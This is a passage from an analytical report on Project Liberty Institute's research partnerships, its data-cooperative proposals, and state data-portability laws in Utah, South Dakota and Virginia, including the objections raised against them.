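Some of the conversations had a practical purpose. For instance, thirty writing lecturers met in seven groups to discuss the future of their programme and identified a mismatch between their workload and their pay. It isn't clear how much of realtalk@MIT the Institute paid for. In its report, the center thanked the offices of MIT's president and provost for their support.

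Researchers at the center have also studied how to make people more comfortable being recorded. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue*, by Kang, Hughes and Roy, examines how disguising speakers' voices affects empathy, trust and the feeling of being heard. The center has built an experimental tool that lets participants change their voices or remove particular words.

Cortico's grant was also supposed to cover RealTalk's move to DSNP, but public sources show only experiments, not a completed move. In July 2024 the MIT Center for Constructive Communication was "experimenting" with adding DSNP to Odessa, a prototype social network, according to Project Liberty's *How to make online discourse more civil* (2024). Odessa is a mobile app in which researchers can test different systems for identity, reputation and moderation. The center's *Project Odessa* describes it as a work in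 progress. Matthew Nay wrote a 2024 master's thesis at MIT on DSNP and whether it gives users more power over their identities and data.

Cortico has continued its conversations with support from other funders. In June 2026 it received a one-year grant to bring its American Conversation Project to public libraries, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Cortico Corporation* (2026). RealTalk has therefore helped sustain a method of public consultation that people use, but there is little sign that it has become an alternative to Facebook or Instagram.

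### The Digitalist Papers and Democratic Commons

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab launched *The Digitalist Papers*, its collection of essays on AI and democracy, in September 2024. The editors were Erik Brynjolfsson, Nathaniel Persily, the computer scientist Alex "Sandy" Pentland and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The 19 contributors included Hoffman and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The essays cover AI's effect on the foundations of American democracy, the use of AI in government, AI regulation, and ways to involve more people in political decisions.

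The Federalist Papers argued for a particular constitution, while the Stanford contributors proposed different ways to govern technology, so the comparison between the two collections is a little misleading. McCourt argued at the launch that people should treat data as part of their personhood and protect it like any other human right, but he was speaking for himself, not for the 19 contributors.

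Project Liberty Institute (2024) called the collection a "cornerstone" of its collaboration with Stanford. The lab led the work, and the Institute supported and publicised it. The two had close personal ties. Tang was a senior fellow at the Institute, and Brynjolfsson and Persily were on the faculty committee that oversaw Stanford's work with Project Liberty. Three other Stanford organisations also supported the launch, including the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre.

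The Institute had a smaller part in Democratic Commons, a French research programme on AI and democracy. Sciences Po, Sorbonne University, the national research centre CNRS and Make.org, which runs online public consultations, launched it before the European elections of June 2024. More than 50 researchers and engineers planned to spend two years defining democratic principles for AI, then measuring how far language models depart from them, and finally developing less biased models and platforms for public participation.

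The French government's France 2030 investment plan and the public investment bank Bpifrance provided €6 million, according to Sorbonne University's *AI & Democracy*. The five partners included the Institute and the AI company Hugging Face. The university did not specify what the Institute would contribute. The €6 million was public money, so it should not be counted as part of the Institute's grants.

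### Fellowships and exchanges

Little public information is available about who took up the fellowships that Stanford planned in 2023, or what Tang's senior fellowship at the Institute involved.

Georgetown's scheme for master's students is better documented. TPP scholars receive a paid job as a research assistant and up to $35,000 towards a year's tuition, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Meet the new Tech & Public Policy scholars*. The scheme had four new scholars and two returning ones in autumn 2025. Joya Wheatfall-Melvin was to help Headley build a public database of AI tools in criminal justice. Two others were to work with DiResta on content moderation and middleware, which is software that lets people choose who filters their social media feeds. It is unclear whether the Institute pays for the scholarships.

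The Institute's main exchange programme is for politicians and officials rather than academics. In June 2025 it joined the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation that promotes cooperation with Europe, and Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, to support the Transatlantic Tech Exchange. The German Marshall Fund had previously brought members of the European Parliament to the United States. According to Project Liberty Institute's *PLI Partners with German Marshall Fund and Stiftung Mercator* (2025), the next stage was a study tour of Europe later in 2025 for American policymakers and innovators, on how to govern AI and data in the public interest. The Institute did not announce how much it would contribute.

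## What does the Institute argue for on data rights and AI, and what has come of it?

The Institute argues that people need control of their data to have any power over social media platforms and AI companies. It thinks getting that control requires a combination of open technology, new laws and different kinds of business. Its cause has had the most success with laws. Utah and South Dakota have passed laws requiring social media companies to let users move their data, but a Virginia bill that would also have covered AI failed.

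### A "third way" for AI

In his early 2026 essay *Charting a Third Way for AI*, Institute president Tillemann rejects both the "accelerationists", who want AI to advance without regulation, and the "doomers", who think human extinction is almost inevitable. He accepts that it is reasonable to fear an AI far more capable than people, but he sees a more immediate danger in "extraction", in which companies train AI on a whole society's knowledge and data and keep the value for themselves.

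He illustrates this with the word "agent". An estate agent has a legal duty to serve the client. An AI agent also carries out tasks for its user, but much of the data and revenue goes to the company that runs it. Tillemann wants a clear boundary between people's data and the AI models that use it, so that people could switch assistants without losing years of conversations. The law would have to support this, because companies gain from keeping customers locked in.

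His model is the LAMP stack, a set of free programs that let developers of the 1990s and 2000s build websites without buying one company's software. The comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. Facebook was built with LAMP software, so open software did not stop a few companies from dominating what people built with it.

### Data cooperatives

The Institute made its most detailed proposal for a different kind of business in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?*, a July 2025 report with the Decentralization Research Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for decentralised technology. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) argue that individual consent is often inadequate because data about one person is usually data about others too. For example, someone who uploads their DNA to a genealogy website also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to it. A cooperative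 would let the whole group make such decisions together.

The report includes case studies by people who run or work with the projects, so they are better evidence of how the projects are designed than of how well they work. The members and the benefits differ a great deal:

- The Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023, pools anonymised data from American credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. Small credit unions get analysis they couldn't afford alone, and they share the income when the exchange sells access to retailers and investors.
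- The Kerala Food Platform in India gives farmers above-market prices and information about what other farmers are producing. It worked through a cooperative bank with more than 1,000 registered farmers. The bank and local self-help groups control the data.
- TRANSFER, a former art gallery, is becoming a cooperative of digital artists. Each artist keeps an archive on a drive in the studio, with encrypted copies across the network, and the members plan to negotiate together over AI training.
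- User Cooperative is developing a web browser that would pay its members a share of the profits.

Only some of these give individuals a direct say. Credit union executives make up the exchange's board, so customers whose anonymised records the exchange sells can influence it only through their credit union.

The browser company has the most explicit formula for sharing profit. Each member receives a share of the year's profit equal to their share of everyone's clicks that year. If the profit were $1 million and a member made 20,000 of 2 billion clicks, the member would receive $10. The formula counts clicks to view advertisements, so it rewards people for spending more time online. To prevent an early takeover, the rules don't let members vote until the company has 1.5 million members and $15 million in total revenue.

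Nicole and colleagues acknowledge that most organisations founded as data cooperatives are still at an early stage. Start-ups need capital, and the legal work can be slow. TRANSFER, for example, spent a year considering governance models, legal forms and countries. The report therefore also covers hybrids that adopt only some features of a cooperative, and alternatives such as data trusts, in which trustees manage data for other people.

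The paper argues that governments should recognise cooperatives as a credible model and support them, as the United States did with cooperatives in farming and electricity. Federal loans helped rural Americans set up electricity cooperatives in the 1930s, and more than 900 now cover over half the country's land area. But those cooperatives supplied places that investors had neglected, whereas a data cooperative has to compete with free services that already hold its members' data. It also can't withhold data that a platform has already copied.

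### Looking after DSNP

The Institute is also the steward of DSNP, which it describes as a public utility. A steward normally publishes the specification and manages changes to it, and developers need to trust the steward not to favour one company's products.

Project Liberty Institute lists seven DSNP advisers. Four are David Clark, an MIT computer scientist; Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor; Wendy Seltzer, who works on digital identity at the internet company Tucows; and Sara Wedeman, a behavioural economics consultant. The other three, Audrey Tang, Deb Roy and Alex Pentland, have worked on projects that the Institute supported.

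The Institute has also published a Blockchain Governance Toolkit with the research project Blockchaingov. The toolkit is part of its older work on how decentralised networks should govern themselves. This is a practical question for DSNP, which no single company is supposed to control.

### What Utah's law requires

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, signed the Digital Choice Act on 27 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority governance in Utah Digital Choice Act (HB 418)*. The state's House had passed it 64 to 1. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2025), the bill that created the Act, defines a social media service as a public website or app on which people create profiles, interact and post content for others to see. It exempts email, cloud storage and document-sharing services, as well as religious organisations that pay no property tax. The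 Act protects anyone in Utah who uses a covered service, however small the company.

The portability clause requires the company to give users a copy of their personal data, where practicable in a format that another service can use. The copy includes the user's social graph, which means their connections, their posts, their reactions to other people's posts, and other people's public reactions to theirs. The company doesn't have to hand over private messages from other people, its algorithms, or conclusions it has drawn about the user.

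The interoperability clause goes further by requiring companies to build an interface through which users can share data continuously with other services. Third parties, which could include a data cooperative, can receive a user's new posts with permission. The interface must use an open protocol, a public technical standard with no licence fees or patent restrictions. Companies must treat other services fairly, but may charge a reasonable fee for heavy use.

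Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces the Act within its existing budget. It can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation or go to court for an injunction and compensation. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each ignored request counted as one, a company that ignored 10,000 requests could be fined up to $25 million.

The legislature revised these rules before they took effect. In March 2026 the legislator John D. Johnson proposed a version of the *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) that would have repealed the Act. It failed, and the governor signed a milder bill, according to LegiList's *HB 408* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) requires a company to get the consent of a user's friends before sharing their data as part of that user's social graph. It also protects companies from penalties for temporary faults that they try in good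 faith to fix.

The original Act was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, and the amendments take effect on 1 July 2027. The most natural reading is that the 2025 rules apply in the meantime. But the legislature struck out the 2026 dates in the headings of the sections it amended, so a company might argue that its duties start in 2027. An earlier draft, the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 408*, expressly gave companies until July 2027 to build the interface. It is unclear whether any large platform has built one for Utah.

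### Moving from one app to another

Suppose Ana, who lives in Salt Lake City, wants to leave Instagram for Kite, an imaginary photo app that accepts transfers. Under the 2025 rules, she can ask Instagram for her photographs, her list of connections, her comments and the public comments under her posts. She can also have Instagram send Kite anything new she posts there.

From July 2027, Instagram must provide the copy within five business days, and Ana can choose to move only part of her data. But her friends' comments are no longer part of her social graph. If she has 200 friends in Utah and 80 agree to let Instagram share their details, Kite should learn about only those 80.

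Kite then has to work out which of its own users they are, because Ana's friend Ben may have a different username on each app. DSNP addresses this by giving a person the same identifier in every app that uses the standard, but Instagram could choose another protocol.

Ana may still be unable to talk to Ben if he stays on Instagram. The amended Act doesn't require any company to accept incoming data, so Instagram could refuse to show him what she posts on Kite. Kite could show her his Instagram posts only with his permission. In practice, the law gives Ana a copy of her data that stays up to date, which is useful but falls well short of letting people on different services talk to each other, as Gmail and Outlook users can.

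### What happened in other states

The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 111* (2026) has the same purpose as Utah's law but is narrower, although Tillemann wrote that South Dakota had adopted "the same law".

| | Utah, 2025 rules | Utah from July 2027 | South Dakota from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of service | Any | Any | Over 100 million monthly users |
| How often data must update | Synchronously | Continuously, in real time | At least every 24 hours, if the user wants continuing exports |
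| Friends' consent | Not spelled out | Required | Not spelled out |
| Duty to accept incoming data | Unclear | None | None |
| Enforcement | State agency, with fines | State agency, with fines | No agency or penalty named |

The most important difference is enforcement. A Utah resident whose request goes unanswered can complain to an agency that can fine the company, but South Dakota's bill doesn't specify who should act on such a complaint.

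Virginia's bill was the most relevant to AI because it would have let people move their "contextual data", such as prompts and conversation histories, from one AI system to another. The Senate passed it by 40 votes to 0 in February 2026, according to VPAP's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026), from a website that tracks Virginia politics. A House committee set it aside by 18 votes to 3 on 9 March, and it failed five days later, according to BillTrack50's *Consumer Data Protection Act* (2026). In April, the Institute still cited "Virginia's version" among its results without mentioning that the bill had failed.

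The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), a bill from the same session, also covered prompts and conversation histories. Neither Utah's law nor South Dakota's gives people this right over data held by AI companies.

### Who did the work?

The Institute counts the legislation among its own results, but other parts of Project Liberty seem to have done much of the work. McBaine (2025), in *Why Utah's Digital Choice Act Will Reshape Social Media in America*, credits Project Liberty with advising Utah's governor and the bill's sponsors on technology that could meet its requirements, and does not mention the Institute. In Virginia, the registered lobbying client was Project Liberty LLC, with Joseph Riley as its main contact, according to VPAP's *Project Liberty LLC*. That arrangement fits the legal limits on lobbying by charities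 such as the Institute.

The Institute contributed at least some of the evidence. Project Liberty's newsletter *Could Utah's new law shift Big Tech* cites the Institute's research on the public's desire to control personal data. McBaine's article gives what appears to be the same finding, that 90% of Americans support laws allowing people to opt out of targeted advertising. The poll supports the Act only indirectly, because opting out of advertisements differs from moving a social graph.

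Tillemann's part in the campaign could count as work for either organisation. *The Utah Model*, Issue One's advertisement for an online discussion of the law, listed him as the head of both.

McBaine also lists a right to have data deleted as one of the Act's three crucial provisions. Utah residents already had that right under an earlier privacy law, as the Ash Center's *Utah Digital Choice Act* explains. The 2025 bill added a right to correct mistakes. The Ash Center is at Harvard, one of the Institute's partner universities, and its article is otherwise favourable to the Act.

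### Objections

NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, asked South Dakota's governor to veto the state's bill. It argued that a user who moves to a less secure app also exposes data about their friends, who never chose that app. This concern is serious because, in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a personality quiz collected data about its users' Facebook friends through an interface Facebook provided.

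Utah requires companies to get the friends' consent first. That protects them but makes the social graph less useful, since many people will ignore the request. The Act also defines a user as someone in Utah, so on a literal reading a company doesn't need the consent of a friend in Nevada. South Dakota has no equivalent rule, though platforms there may set reasonable privacy and security terms for transfers.

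NetChoice also called the interfaces "backdoors" for hackers. The word is misleading, because a backdoor normally bypasses security, whereas these interfaces work with a user's permission. But every new connection gives attackers another target, and a thief who takes over an account could ask for its data. South Dakota lets platforms block malicious activity, which should help if they don't use security as an excuse to block competitors.

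The cost of building and maintaining an interface is another problem, particularly in Utah. A small photo app has the same basic duties there as Instagram, although the law is supposed to help small companies compete. South Dakota's threshold of 100 million users exempts small companies.

The laws also may not weaken large platforms much. A person who moves their data from Instagram may lose contact with everyone who stays, and that is the main reason people don't leave. The Ash Center compares the laws to the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change provider, but customers of every other network can still call a number that has moved. Portability will help most when a whole group wants to move together, or when someone uses two apps and wants to post to both.

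Requiring platforms to accept posts from competitors would do more, but it would also strengthen the legal case against the laws. NetChoice argued that forcing a platform to carry a competitor's content violates the platform's right to free speech. That argument is weak against South Dakota's law, which expressly doesn't require platforms to import anything. NetChoice also objected that the state would be taking companies' property without compensation and regulating a national service. It warned of immediate legal challenges, but the governor signed the bill four days later, on 10 March 2026, according to LegiScan's *SD SB111* (2026). No lawsuit against either state's law appears to have followed, though one could still be filed before South Dakota's law takes effect.

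Individual data rights don't address some harms from AI. Moving a chat history to another company doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, help a worker replaced by the model, or make a dangerous system safe. The Institute's own report on cooperatives describes similar limits to individual consent, yet the laws its president promotes rely on individuals to decide what happens to their data. Cooperatives could overcome some of these limits by bargaining over AI training, as TRANSFER's artists hope to do, but they are still too small to have much influence over a large AI company.

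McCourt has an interest in laws that could increase demand for technology he funds. In *Social Media Platforms Shouldn't Own Your Identity*, McCourt and Cox presented the Utah law as a way to give people control over data that represents their personhood. But Project Liberty had advised legislators on the technology while developing a protocol that could meet the law's requirements, and the Institute holds tokens that may gain value if more people use the network.

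The Act doesn't require DSNP. The Ash Center also names ActivityPub, which Meta's Threads uses, and the AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses, as open protocols. Meta could therefore build on a standard it already uses. However, Utah's 2025 definition of an open protocol called for a "common data infrastructure" to which several services could contribute. That arguably fits DSNP's shared social graph better than ActivityPub's messages between separate servers. Utah has since removed the part about contributing, and South Dakota asks only for a common data standard.

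Utah's regulator can also publish a list of approved protocols. A company that uses one of them is presumed to be treating other services fairly, which it would otherwise have to show. Being listed would therefore benefit DSNP, and the Institute would have a financial stake in any advice it gave the regulator about which protocols to approve.
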